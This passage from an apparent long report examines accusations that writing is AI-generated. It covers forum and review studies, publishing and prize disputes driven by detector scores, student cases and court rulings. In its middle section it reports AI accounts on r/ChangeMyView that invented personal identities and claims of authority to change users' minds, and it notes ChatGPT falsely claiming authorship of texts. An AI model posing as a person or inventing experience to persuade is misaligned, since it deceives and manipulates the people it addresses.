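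The posting speed was strong evidence. One answer, to a question for people who had once been suicidal, ran to about 200 words, which would take a person five minutes to type at 40 words a minute. A person could paste text prepared earlier, but could not write fresh answers to new questions every minute for days. The prose was much less suspicious. That answer credited the writer's parents, teachers and friends, and it had drawn 157 upvotes and heartfelt replies.

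The commenters on Porr's post had only its wording to go on, while Winston and the others had the account's whole history and could ask someone with access to the source. They took their suspicion to a forum where people knew the model well, and the developer confirmed it there.

### When "AI" became an insult

Since then, accusations have become far more common, and their language has changed. Miklian and Katsos (2026), in *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, analysed 25 million comments on Hacker News and Reddit from between 2023 and 2026. They had a language model judge 7,500 sampled accusations of AI use, and sorted 300 confirmed ones by what the accuser was trying to do. "Confirmed" means that the comment was an accusation, not that the accusation was true.

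The share of accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold on both sites. Miklian and Katsos also tracked older terms for fake comments, such as "shill" and "astroturf", to check whether people were becoming more suspicious or ruder in general. Those terms did not rise in the same way. By the end, "slop" accounted for 94% of the insulting mentions, and the tone had moved from mockery toward policing who belonged in the conversation.

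Calling a text "slop" criticizes its quality as well as its origin. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) traces the word to around 1400 and notes that users of anonymous forums in the 2010s applied it to films and other culture they thought lazy and generic. People later applied it to AI-generated images, and in June 2025 Cambridge Dictionary added a definition that covers very low-quality online content, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". By that definition, a person can write slop. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) also notes that readers can see human writing as slop and don't see all machine text that way. LinkedIn now has a button labeled "Seems Like AI Slop", according to 404 Media's *AI Slop* page. A user who clicks it may mean that a post is machine-written, or just that it is bad.

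Miklian and Katsos then tested whether accusers were picking out comments that looked machine-written. They compared accused comments with matched comments that weren't accused, using features of prose that statistically separate AI text from human text. Those features did not predict who was accused. This fits the earlier finding that readers judging online profiles relied on the wrong cues, although here the accusers chose their own targets rather than answering a researcher's question.

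The test doesn't show whether any single comment was machine-written. Suppose 100 of 1,000 accused comments were machine-written, and so were 100 of the 1,000 matched ones. The two groups would look alike, and the accusers would have done no better than picking at random, but 100 of their accusations would still be true. Nobody knows who wrote most comments from these years, so the researchers could not count the true accusations. An accuser may also have noticed something outside the prose, such as the speed that gave thegentlemetre away. Someone unfairly accused can cite the study as a reason to distrust accusations in general, but not as evidence that they wrote a particular comment.

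### A text that doesn't suit its setting

If the marks of machine text don't predict an accusation, something else must. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, suggest that readers react to a mismatch between a text and what they expect in that context. They collected 11,882 cases between October 2024 and September 2026 in which English Wikipedia editors had added a banner marking a page as AI-generated. They also asked 74 high school and university students in Vermont what makes writing seem machine-made.

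Students took a neutral tone and lack of emotion as signs of AI, while Wikipedia editors took enthusiasm and promotional language as signs. Both reactions make sense if people suspect writing that doesn't fit its setting. Gushing prose stands out in an encyclopedia, which should be neutral, and a flat message stands out among friends. Someone who uses a style that suits one setting in the other could therefore draw suspicion in either without using AI.

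Some accusations of using AI are meant as criticism rather than as a claim about where the text came from. In one study, students read a short conversation in which one person says "this feels very chatgpt", and some took the remark as a way of dismissing or scolding the other person.

Wikipedia editors who flag text as AI-written now give reasons more often, but the reasons have become less informative. Before December 2025, only 52 of 2,717 flags came with a reason. Since then, about 65% have. The reasons have become shorter, and a growing share only cite a community noticeboard without identifying anything in the text. Editors collect typical signs of AI writing on a shared page, and later editors borrow its wording, so the same phrase under many flags may trace back to one list. The three most active editors placed 70% of the flags. Morgenstern and colleagues did not check whether the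 editors were right, so we can't tell from the flags how reliable the list is.

### Books that are older than the technology

Online comments rarely come with proof of who wrote them, but a book's publication date can prove an accuser wrong. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Victor Dibia examined 863 one- to three-star Amazon reviews of 78 bestsellers in eight categories. A language model flagged 38 reviews as accusing the book of being machine-written, but a closer reading showed that two of them made no such claim.

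Two of the accusations were about books published before GPT-3 existed. In 2024, a reviewer wrote that most of a 2018 book was AI-generated. In 2025, another thought a 2019 book read as if someone had copied it from ChatGPT. Both reviewers had presumably noticed something they disliked and picked the wrong explanation. Publication dates can't show whether the other 34 accusations were right, so more than two may have been wrong.

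A book's subject affects how readily readers accuse it of being machine-written. Books about generative AI drew the accusation in 13 of 37 critical reviews, or 35%, compared with less than 6% in every other category. Some of that difference may reflect real machine text, because that category had the most self-published titles. Dibia therefore compared only reviews that complained strongly of shallow content. Among these, 13.0% of the reviews of AI books also accused the book of AI authorship, compared with 7.0% for books on other technical subjects and 4.4% for books on history, gardening or self-help. The groups of books still differ in other ways, including their publishers, but the gap is consistent with the subject itself prompting readers to suspect AI.

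The reasons reviewers gave were mostly complaints about quality. The last column gives an assessment of how well each reason would separate a machine from a person who writes badly.

| Main reason in the review | Reviews (of 36) | Does it point to a machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Prose style, such as dashes or repetitive structure | 8 | Weakly |
| No reason given | 7 | No |
| Shallow or generic content | 7 | Hardly |
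| Poor writing or editing | 4 | Hardly |
| Visible AI output, such as generated images | 4 | Yes, for the part where it appears |
| Author who seems not to exist | 3 | Somewhat; a person can use a false name |
| Factual errors | 2 | Weakly |
| Unlike the author's other books | 1 | Weakly; it could be a ghostwriter |

Some reviewers treated bad grammar as a sign of AI, whereas the practised readers in Russell and colleagues' experiment associated AI with flawless grammar. One reviewer of a security exam guide could not tell whether it was AI slop, badly edited, or written by someone whose first language wasn't English.

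Dibia distinguishes "ambient" suspicion, where only one reviewer calls a book AI-generated, from corroborated suspicion, where several reviewers of the same book independently give concrete evidence. Of the 20 books that drew at least one accusation, eight drew two or more, and for four of those eight the reviewers also pointed to things like generated images or an author they couldn't trace. One was a gardening guide whose accuser said that the author didn't exist and the photos showed the wrong plants.

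Several accusers without concrete evidence are much less persuasive. A guide to an IT certification exam, from an established publisher, drew four accusations, all based on its writing or on no evidence at all. Such guides follow the published exam objectives and are formulaic by design, so four readers could each dislike that style and blame a machine. The accusations may not have been independent either. Amazon shows the reviews that customers find most helpful first, and the accusations Dibia studied were among them, so a later reviewer could have repeated an earlier accusation.

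Dibia proposes that a platform should raise a warning only when several reviewers agree and cite concrete evidence. That rule would have flagged four of the 20 accused books. It would not have flagged the two older books, each of which had only one accuser. Nobody has established whether the four books contain machine text, so the rule's error rate is unknown.

### What accusers are right about

People who accuse others of using AI often have a real grievance, such as the time they lose reading machine text. According to Data & Society, moderators at arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. Now they also get polished papers that are full of citations but meaningless, and they often can't recognize them without careful reading. In September 2025, arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions. Readers can no longer take good prose as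 a sign that the author put in some work.

According to 404 Media, arXiv introduced a one-year ban in 2026 for authors whose papers contain unmistakable evidence that nobody checked a model's output, such as invented references. The rule penalizes careless authors, not everyone who used a model. Many complaints about slop are also strongest when they object to carelessness, since an empty paper wastes a reader's time no matter who wrote it.

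Volunteers carry much of this burden. Gilbert (2026), who moderates the Reddit forum AskHistorians, where experts answer history questions, calls the work of keeping machine text out "as grueling as it is fraught" in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*. Gilbert cites estimates that machines write about 5% of the content on Reddit and Wikipedia and as much as 40% on LinkedIn, and partly credits volunteer moderators for the difference.

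Those estimates are rough, but they show that an accuser's chance of being right depends heavily on the platform. If a reader were as accurate as the admissions officers, their suspicions about randomly chosen posts would be right about 10% of the time on Reddit and 57% on LinkedIn.

Accusers also object to being deceived, sometimes even when the text is good. From November 2024 to March 2025, a team at the University of Zurich ran dozens of AI accounts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, notes that the forum's moderators did not know about the project, and calls it "grade A slop" even though the researchers had read each comment before posting it.

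Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. More than two thirds contained either an invented identity for the writer or an appeal to the identity of the person being answered, and nearly all contained a claim to authority. Users had therefore weighed invented personal experience, and a user who suspected one of those accounts would have been right. Since such suspicions can be correct, it is unreasonable to treat every accusation as prejudice, as some Hacker News users did with Porr's post.

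Hacker News's guidelines now ban generated and AI-edited comments. But by May 2026, in a thread about *the rise of low quality "This is LLM" comments*, users were complaining about the accusers. One replied that people should flag both the generated comments and the accusations, meaning report them through the site. Flagging lets a reader act on a suspicion without publicly accusing the writer.

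## What happened to writers who were publicly suspected?

A novelist with a contract or a scientist with a paper under review usually can't ignore an accusation of using AI, because an editor, agent or prize committee has to decide what to do about it. The cases below run from late 2023 to November 2026. Most concern models much newer than GPT-3, but the suspicions rested on familiar evidence, such as a reader's impression or a detector's score. Every writer named here has publicly denied using AI to write the work, and nobody has published proof of who or what wrote the disputed text.

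### E. M. Wolkovich's paper

In November 2023, the scientist E. M. Wolkovich received reviews of a paper on grafting experiments, and one reviewer alleged that ChatGPT had written it. Wolkovich writes in *I've been mistaken for a chatbot* (2024) that the handling editor repeated the claim without endorsing it, adding only that the writing style seemed "unusual".

Neither the reviewer nor the editor gave further evidence, such as a detector score, and the editor did not explain what was unusual. One reader's impression was weak evidence in 2023, since untrained readers in experiments suspected that about a third of human-written texts were machine-generated.

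Wolkovich denied it. Within two days she had made a file called "tryingtoproveIamnotchatbot" and pasted in the paper's history from GitHub, a service that records each saved change to a project. She never sent it to the journal, partly because she did not think she should have to.

Wolkovich took the matter to a senior editor instead, and learned that the journal already let authors use ChatGPT if they disclosed it. The editor had not imagined that she and her co-authors would be so offended. Someone who regards ChatGPT as a permitted tool can take the remark as a comment on style, but for an author who has declared no such use, it is an accusation of concealment. The journal also suggested wording changes that might make her sound less like ChatGPT to reviewers, including a change to "the tyranny of terroir", a phrase she had written herself. Wolkovich asked where that would end, since models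 would learn whatever wording authors switched to.

The accusation became public only because Wolkovich wrote about it, on a statistics blog and in a careers column in *Nature*, so the public account is hers. What the reviewer had noticed remains unknown. Hackaday's *AI’s Existence Is All It Takes To Be Accused Of Being One* (2024) objected that a casual accusation of fraud with "zero evidence" had met so little resistance.

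### Mia Ballard's *Shy Girl*

Mia Ballard self-published the horror novel *Shy Girl* in February 2025. It came out in Britain that November, and Hachette, one of the largest American publishers, planned a US edition for 2026. Readers alleged online that AI had written the book. *The New York Times* then approached Hachette with what the newspaper said was evidence, according to *A popular horror novel was pulled over AI concerns* (Wall, 2026).

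The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books* reports that Max Spero, who runs Pangram, tested the novel, and the result suggested that AI had generated 78% of the text. The newspaper also ran several detectors and listed recurring patterns, including gaps in logic, melodramatic adjectives and groups of three. Those patterns are weaker evidence than the score, because people write melodramatic horror too.

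Ballard denied using AI. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves* reports her account that she wrote the book entirely by herself, and that an associate then did a lot of editing and formatting and may have run it through AI. Other outlets call this person an editor, a friend, or an acquaintance she had hired to work on the self-published version. Ballard declined to give the *Times* details because she was pursuing legal action.

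Hachette cancelled the American edition of Ballard's book in March 2026. The British edition had sold about 1,800 copies. Ballard told the *Times* that her mental health was at an all-time low and her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do".

The 78% score doesn't show who used a model, or whether the model drafted the passages or only polished them, so it could be high whether Ballard's account or her critics' is true. An unedited manuscript, or a statement from the person who did the editing, would show which is true. The A.V. Club's report did not name that person.

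Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026) quotes a publishing blogger who wrote that Hachette had "sullied and cancelled" Ballard without giving her a chance to defend herself in public. She did reply in the newspaper, but a reply printed beside a score of 78% is a poor substitute for a hearing, especially when a lawsuit limits what the writer can say.

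### The Commonwealth Short Story Prize

More than 7,800 writers entered the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize. The Commonwealth Foundation announced five regional winners in May, and the literary magazine *Granta* published their stories. Scroll.in reports that the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi almost immediately suggested that passages in the Caribbean winner's story were typical of ChatGPT's language. A research scientist at Pangram also commented publicly on the prize's stories.

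The Foundation took a month to investigate. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, its director-general, Farook (2026), says that the Foundation questioned all five regional winners about their creative process, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges. The winners cooperated fully, and the Foundation concluded that "AI was not used to write the winning stories". It was due to announce the overall winner on 30 June, and it chose the writer whose story had set off the dispute, according to the blog Repeating Islands, which relays a report in *The Daily Star* of Bangladesh.

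The Foundation ran no detector. Farook cites concerns about ownership and consent for unpublished work, and adds that detectors can't provide conclusive evidence on their own. The first concern is a good reason not to upload thousands of entries, but it applies less to five stories already published in *Granta*. Without running a detector, the Foundation also gave no direct answer to the people who had relied on one.

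Still, before deciding, the Foundation looked at evidence that isn't available to a detector. Outsiders have to take its word, because its statement doesn't describe what the drafts contained and it was reviewing its own judges' choice. *Granta* changed its editorial policy. Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026) called the affair "not fully resolved, even with the writers cleared".

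### Jerry Falade's lost contract

Jerry Falade, a PhD student at Southern Methodist University in Texas, sold a crime novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*, and another book to Macmillan's imprint Minotaur for more than $2 million after a 14-way auction. In July 2026, his agents withdrew the novel. KERA's *SMU student loses book deal worth over $2 million* (2026) reports that an editor had raised concerns about AI roughly halfway through the submission process.

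Nobody has said what those concerns were based on. The agents told publishers that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved from origin to completion" and could not substantiate Falade's earlier assurance that he had used no AI to write or edit it, but they did not allege that AI had written the book. One agent told a trade magazine that Falade had given conflicting answers. According to The Currency's *AI Has Plunged the Book Publishing Industry Into Utter Chaos*, the agency acknowledged in its letter that the case raises many questions about authorship, but called them "questions for another day".

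Falade denied the allegation on social media and later told *The Wall Street Journal* that he had used AI for research but not for writing. According to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026), he says nobody asked him about AI and he did not consent to anyone running the book through detectors. His agents say they did ask, and one of them denies that they used detection software.

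The two sides disagree about simple facts as well as about authorship. Messages between them might show whether the agents asked and what Falade answered. The wording of the questions could also explain some of the apparent conflict. A novelist who looked things up with a chatbot could truthfully answer no to "Did AI write this?" and yes to "Did you use AI?" The agents have not said which answers conflicted, so it is unknown whether that happened here.

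Falade, who is Black, also alleged racial bias. In a statement to *The Guardian*, quoted in Katsha's *$2M Book Deal for Black Author Falls Apart Over AI Use Allegations* (2026), he said that three Black authors had won major deals that year and that all three deals were later cancelled or disrupted over suspicions of AI use. He added that popular white writers who openly use AI were "still doing fine".

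This charge is partly about whom publishers check, which is separate from whether detectors make more mistakes on some people's writing. Suppose 1,000 Black authors and 1,000 white authors all write without AI, and a detector wrongly flags 1% of manuscripts from either group. If publishers scan 500 of the Black authors' manuscripts and 100 of the white authors', they will wrongly flag about five Black authors and one white author, even though the detector's error rate is the same for both groups. The same thing can happen without software if editors doubt some writers more readily than others. Three cases can't show that this happened, because that would require counting how many authors in each group publishers questioned and how many they did not.

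The contract ended. Falade hired a lawyer and said he would still try to publish the book. Plagiarism Today argues that the agents must have had serious reservations, because they gave up a commission of at least $300,000. That is a fair reason to think they were worried, but a much weaker reason to think they were right. Agents also have to sell their other clients' books to the same publishers, so a doubt alone can hurt them.

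### Two novelists in the autumn of 2026

Thélyson Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, had a bestseller in France with *C'était ça ou mourir*, a novel about a Haitian's journey to Canada. In September 2026, an anonymous account on X cited a result from Pangram to allege that the novel was written "almost entirely by artificial intelligence". Orélien denied using AI. The book won one French prize on a Monday, and by that Friday the Goncourt Academy had removed it from the shortlist for the country's most prestigious one (Cordingley, 2026, *Ghostwriting or Genius?*).

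His Canadian publisher, Boréal, ended its relationship with him in October. By then an outside analysis had produced a new type of evidence, traces of AI-related markers in the metadata of certain files (the information a file carries about how it was made). But Boréal could not establish how AI had been used, and said there might never be a definite answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). The novel is in French, and the large tests of Pangram described earlier mainly used English, so their very low error rates may not apply to it.

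de Vignemont (2026), in *The French Far Right Has Opened Pangram’s Box*, argues that the denunciation looked like a victory for intellectual integrity but served a different project, which the title attributes to the far right. An accuser's motive has no bearing on whether a score is correct. It does bear on which book somebody chose to scan, and on whether the same person would have published a result that cleared the author.

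Kathryn O'Connor Mertens lost her agent in November over suspected AI use in her debut novel, *Wild Horse Country*, which had already sold in several countries. A Substack note by Schmidt reproduces a newsletter's account of the case with the agent's letter. The agent had learned of concerns about the book at nine that morning. When the agent took her on, O'Connor Mertens had said categorically that she had not used AI. She now produced eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but the agent still found "a significant question-mark" over the novel. O'Connor Mertens publicly denied the allegation and said that her drafts, handwritten notes and research would show that she had written the book.

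The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* lists her evidence, which is much like what the Commonwealth Foundation accepted. But the Foundation took a month to decide, whereas the agent sent the letter the same day.

Schmidt asks why Pangram flagged the manuscript when two other detectors had not. How much those two verdicts count depends on how accurate the detectors are. A "human" verdict from a detector that misses 3% of machine text cuts the odds of machine authorship to about a thirtieth of what they were, while the same verdict from a detector as weak as OpenAI's 2023 classifier cuts them by only about a fifth. Because the other two detectors are unnamed, nobody can tell whether their verdicts should outweigh Pangram's.

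### Newspaper opinion pieces

*Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026) describes a University of Maryland study that used the detector Pangram to check 186,000 articles published by 1,500 American newspapers in the summer of 2025. Pangram flagged more than 9% of them as containing AI text, including some in the opinion sections of *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

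The overall finding is hard to explain by error. Pangram flagged 9 per cent of 186,000 articles, or about 16,700. If it wrongly flagged 0.5% of human articles, far more than the large tests found, at most about 930 of those flags would be false. That would still be up to one flagged article in 18, and a columnist cannot tell from the total whether theirs is one of them.

Opinion pieces are also difficult because the person in the byline may be a politician or an executive whose staff wrote the draft. A flagged contributor could truthfully deny using a chatbot even if an aide had used one. Others may have asked a model only to tidy their grammar, or may not have used one at all. Some journalists have admitted using generative AI, including some who wrote for the *Times* and *Fortune*. Others say they were wrongly flagged, as Farr does in *My op-ed was flagged as AI. It wasn’t*. A flag doesn't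 distinguish between these cases.

### Why a second run can give a different answer

An editor who doubts such a label will probably run the column through a detector again. The second result can differ from the first even if both testers use the same company's detector and neither makes a mistake.

One reason is that companies release new versions of their detectors. A column that scored just above the threshold in one version may score just below it in the next. The company may also change the labels, for example by adding a category for text that a person wrote and a model edited.

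The testers may also have scored different text. Researchers usually take the published article, which has been copy-edited, while an editor may have the writer's original file. Someone copying a web page can accidentally include a caption or a biographical note, and someone in a hurry may paste only the first few paragraphs.

Suppose a person wrote the first 400 words of an 800-word column, a chatbot polished the next 200, and a chatbot wrote the last 200. Even a detector that never erred would give very different figures, depending on the excerpt and on how it classified the polished part:

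| Text tested | Machine share if polished text counts | Machine share if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Whole column | 50% | 25% |
| First 400 words | 0% | 0% |
| Last 400 words | 100% | 50% |

A researcher could report that the column "contains AI text" while an editor who tested the opening found none, and both would be right. To compare two results, a reader needs to know the detector version, the exact text tested and what the labels mean. If all three match, the second run will normally give the same result as the first. This confirms that the first tester reported the result accurately, but it adds no evidence about who wrote the column.

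### How suspicion does its damage

A detector score can be produced and repeated quickly, but evidence against it takes time to gather. According to Plagiarism Today, Falade's deal fell apart within hours. O'Connor Mertens's agent wrote to colleagues on the day the concerns arrived. The Commonwealth Foundation needed a month to clear its winners, and anyone could repeat the accusation while they waited. "78% AI-generated" also fits in a headline, whereas Ballard's explanation requires a reader to know that people other than the author may work on a book and that a detector measures the final wording.

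Denials carry little weight, because almost everyone accused of using AI denies it. If 95% of wrongly accused writers deny using AI, and so do 90% of those who did use it, a denial lowers the odds of machine authorship by only about 5%. These percentages are invented, but any plausible ones give a similar result. Writers therefore need other evidence, and many have kept none, because until recently nobody expected novelists to show how they wrote a sentence. According to Plagiarism Today, it is possible, even likely, that Falade is telling the truth and lost the contract because he could not prove it to his agents' satisfaction.

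Most people who publicize a score have no obligation to follow a fair process. A university that accuses a student normally has to state the charge and hear a reply, but the anonymous account that accused Orélien had no duty to warn him, test his earlier books for comparison, or post a correction. A newspaper will usually ask for comment, but it does not hold a hearing. Agents and publishers have contracts with their authors, and O'Connor Mertens's agency has a clause that prohibits AI use. Such a clause does not necessarily explain how the agency will decide whether an author has broken it.

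Publishers also have reasons to act on suspicions they could never prove. The US Copyright Office said in 2025 that AI-generated material qualifies for copyright only if a human contributed "sufficient expressive elements", and that prompts alone are not enough. A publisher could therefore pay millions for a novel and not fully own the copyright. The publishing expert Jane Friedman told KERA that publishers were also responding to public backlash. Cancelling one book costs a large publisher relatively little, so it may do so on suspicion too weak to justify a finding of misconduct, even though the cancellation looks like such a finding to the public.

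Not all publishers respond this way. *The Atlantic* reported that *Daggermouth*, a popular dystopian romance by H. M. Wolfe, contained "substantial AI text". Wolfe denied this through a lawyer, saying that AI had no place in the writing process, and the publisher also denied it. What happens to a suspected writer therefore depends partly on how much doubt their publisher will tolerate.

### What the detector's makers and critics reply

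Spero told CJR that Pangram suffers from the reputation of its predecessors. People have seen "a dozen AI detectors that sucked", he said, and ask why they should believe his is good. He has a strong case on error rates, since independent tests found Pangram far more accurate than the tools of 2023. He also sees a duty to readers, asking, "If you're not going to bother writing your newsletter, why should I read it?"

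That argument is reasonable for people who pass off machine writing as their own, but the critics are mostly concerned about everyone else. In 2026, the newsletter platform Substack agreed to let readers scan posts with Pangram. Substack co-founder Chris Best argued that doubts about authorship threaten the livelihoods of writers, including those who use AI thoughtfully. A content creator called the arrangement "guilty until proven human", and another critic spoke of witch hunts. Spero disputes other claims on Substack that the tool uses a lot of water and collects writers' data.

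Both sides can be right, since even a detector with a 0.03% false positive rate would wrongly flag about 300 of every million posts that people wrote unaided. The writers of those posts would have to defend themselves to their subscribers, very few of whom would know how to interpret the score.

The score also wouldn't show the writer what to answer. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026), a report for the US broadcaster NPR, describes writers who say that editors' detection tools falsely flagged them and who wonder what triggered the result. Wolkovich was in the same position in 2023 with a human reviewer, though the reviewer could at least have been asked to explain.

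Friedman has yet to see a process that everyone would accept, and expects publishers to combine software, human judgment and a closer relationship with the author. The Commonwealth Foundation has begun talks with other organizations about how literary prizes should use detectors.

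## What counts as proof of who wrote a text?

Since early 2023, universities have had to decide whether a machine wrote a student's text, a question publishers and prize committees have faced only recently. Some accused students have gone to court, where both sides had to put their evidence on record.

### The instructor who asked ChatGPT

In May 2023, a class of graduating seniors at Texas A&M University–Commerce learned that they would all receive incomplete grades. Their agricultural sciences instructor, Jared Mumm, had pasted each final assignment into ChatGPT twice and asked whether it had written the text. According to NBC 5's *TAMU-Commerce Instructor Accuses Class of Using ChatGPT on Final Assignments*, the answer was yes for every assignment.

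Some students sent Mumm timestamps from Google Docs, which records when a document changes. Kotaku's *Entire Class Of College Students Almost Failed Over False AI Accusations* (2023) reports that, according to a Reddit user who publicized the case, Mumm refused to "grade AI bullshit". Texas A&M University-Commerce then announced that nobody had failed. It had cleared several students, several others had chosen to write a new assignment, and one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course. KETR's *ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media* (2023) reports that Mumm reversed his position and, according to the Reddit user, apologized.

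ChatGPT in 2023 had no record of what it had written for other people. When asked whether it had written a text, it generated a plausible reply, as it did for any other request. OpenAI tells teachers on its help pages that such replies "are random and have no basis in fact". When a Forbes writer pasted in some of their own sentences, ChatGPT replied that it had written them.

A test that labels every text machine-written catches all machine texts but also flags all human ones. Its likelihood ratio is 1, so its result doesn't change the probability of machine authorship, even if the test is repeated. The one student's confession doesn't vindicate the method, since ChatGPT had also said it wrote the innocent students' papers. Mumm did have some grounds for suspicion. According to the Reddit user, two students had admitted using ChatGPT earlier in the semester, which raised the base rate for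 the class but didn't show which other papers a machine had written.

In May 2026, the magazine *Granta* drew similar mockery for asking Claude whether AI had written the disputed Commonwealth prize story. Desai and colleagues think the magazine was only a few months early, since the best models of late 2026 judge prose about as well as Pangram. But asking a chatbot to judge a text is different from asking whether it wrote the text. Researchers can measure how often a model judges correctly, and anyone who relies on its judgment should be able to name the model and its error rate.

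### Students and Turnitin

In the Bloomberg Businessweek investigation *AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, Davalos and Yin (2024) report that Moira Olmsted, who was training online to be a teacher at Central Methodist University, received a zero for a reading summary in 2023 because a detector had flagged it. Her teacher said the detector had flagged her work at least once before. Olmsted replied that she is autistic and writes in a formulaic way. She got the grade changed but was warned that the teacher would treat another flagged assignment like plagiarism.

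Her usual style could easily set off another flag, so Olmsted began recording her screen while she wrote and changing her vocabulary and syntax.

Turnitin flagged an essay by Marley Stevens, a student at the University of North Georgia, who said she had written it herself, using only Grammarly's spelling and grammar checks. After a hearing, the university put her on academic probation for a year. In their own test, Davalos and Yin found that Grammarly's corrections barely changed a detector's score, while its options to "improve" an essay or make it sound academic changed the score from 100% human to 100% AI. A high AI score could therefore come from a dishonest student or from an honest one who clicked the wrong button. The flag doesn't fit Stevens's account well, but one test of one tool can't show that she was lying.

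Turnitin told Businessweek that it wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of whole documents. It had also given a false positive rate of 4% for single sentences. If that means Turnitin marks four in a hundred human sentences, a 50-sentence essay written without AI will have two marked sentences on average, so a few highlighted lines are very weak evidence that a machine wrote the text. The company declined to let the reporters test its detector.

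GPTZero and Copyleaks flagged 1% to 2% of 500 application essays that Texas A&M had received in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT was released, in some cases with near-total certainty. They flagged about 9% of 305 essays from the following summer, or about 27. At the earlier error rate, between three and six of those 27 would be mistakes. Most of the flags were probably right, but the scores can't be used to tell which ones.

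Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in 2023, noting that the tool would have wrongly flagged hundreds of papers a year as partly machine-written. But Times Higher Education reported that 98% of Turnitin's customers had adopted the detector by July 2023.

Without a detector, teachers can still falsely accuse students based on their own impressions. Adam Lloyd, who teaches English at the University of Maryland, told Businessweek that he prefers intuition to Turnitin, and that he talks with a student he suspects instead of making an accusation. The conversation is the useful part of his approach, because untrained readers in the experiments described earlier suspected about a third of human texts of being machine-written.

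### What courts have decided

Judges usually ask whether a university followed its own rules and had enough evidence to meet its standard of proof. They seldom rule on who wrote the essay. Many American universities use "more likely than not", which means any probability above 50%. "Beyond reasonable doubt" is far stricter, although no court gives it a number. If an essay had even odds of being machine-written, a flag from OpenAI's 2023 classifier raised the probability to 74%, which meets the lower standard but not the stricter one.

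| Case | Main evidence | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| First-year essay, Adelphi University, New York | Turnitin score of 100% | Judge annulled the finding, January 2026 |
| Doctoral exam, University of Minnesota | Graders' judgment, matches with ChatGPT's answers, inconsistent testimony | Court upheld the expulsion, February 2026 |
| Three students in the Netherlands | Faulty references | Court cleared one and upheld two findings, summer 2026 |
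| Master's thesis, Dubai | Invented rulings and references, detector results | Court upheld the dismissal, October 2026 |

A detector score mattered most in the Adelphi case. Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, wrote a history essay with help from a tutor in the university's support program. His professor reported him after Turnitin returned its score. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being machine-written. The university recorded a violation and sent him to a plagiarism workshop.

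Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, annulled Adelphi's finding and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. The professor had later advised Newby to contest the result and to tell the integrity office that the essay was not written with AI, which undercut the original report. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice. The integrity officer had not considered the detector results from Newby's parents, and had then decided the appeal as well.

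These are all faults in how Adelphi handled the accusation. Marber did not rule on whether Turnitin is reliable or whether Newby wrote the essay, so the decision sets no precedent that detector scores are worthless. A university that had the same score but gave the student a fair hearing might have won. Newby's mother told Newsday that the family had spent six figures on legal costs, and few students could afford that to contest a workshop requirement.

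The University of Minnesota successfully defended an expulsion for AI use without relying on a detector. It had expelled Haishan Yang, a third-year doctoral student, over an eight-hour exam in August 2024 that prohibited AI tools. According to a law firm's summary, LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University’s Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025), the graders found his answers inconsistent with his earlier writing and similar to ChatGPT's in wording and examples. A panel found it more likely than not that he had used AI. Brown (2026), in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, reports that the panel also pointed to his irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and contradictory testimony. The state's Court of Appeals concluded that substantial evidence supported the finding.

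The panel also credited the graders' ability to recognize machine writing. That is the weakest part of the case, because some readers have this skill and most do not, and nothing in the reported findings shows that anyone tested these graders. The matches with ChatGPT's answers could be much stronger evidence, but their strength depends on two facts about the comparison:

- Well-prepared students and chatbots may both give the textbook answer. A shared phrase means more if none of the other candidates used it.
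- ChatGPT words its answer differently each time. Someone who generates 50 answers is more likely to find a close match than someone who generates one, so the accuser should report how many there were.

Yang disputed this evidence, alleging that one professor, Hannah Neprash, had removed a summary paragraph and a header from ChatGPT's response and changed bold text to plain before sharing it, according to Best of SNO. A court filing called the differences trivial. At the hearing, Yang's advocate tried to generate new answers to challenge the comparison, but the chair stopped the demonstration because the panel did not create new evidence. The rule is understandable, but generating new answers was the most direct way to see how often ChatGPT produced the phrases in question.

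The Dutch Council of State, the country's highest court for education, applied the stricter standard in three rulings, requiring universities to establish AI fraud beyond reasonable doubt. Erasmus Magazine's *AI in thesis is not always fraud, rules highest education court* describes the three cases. In one, a marketing student in Groningen had nonexistent sources in his thesis bibliography. He admitted at once that he had asked ChatGPT to reorganize the list, and he produced an earlier version without the errors. The university still found fraud, because three references in the main text were missing from the bibliography and it assumed they were invented too.

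According to Cursor's *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (2026), the judge looked up the three references and, with "a simple search", found a suitable source for each, by the named author and from the right year. The court cleared the student and treated the faulty bibliography as grounds for a lower mark. A student in Rotterdam lost her case because she had used ChatGPT to compile whole bibliographies and had not properly declared it, as her program required.

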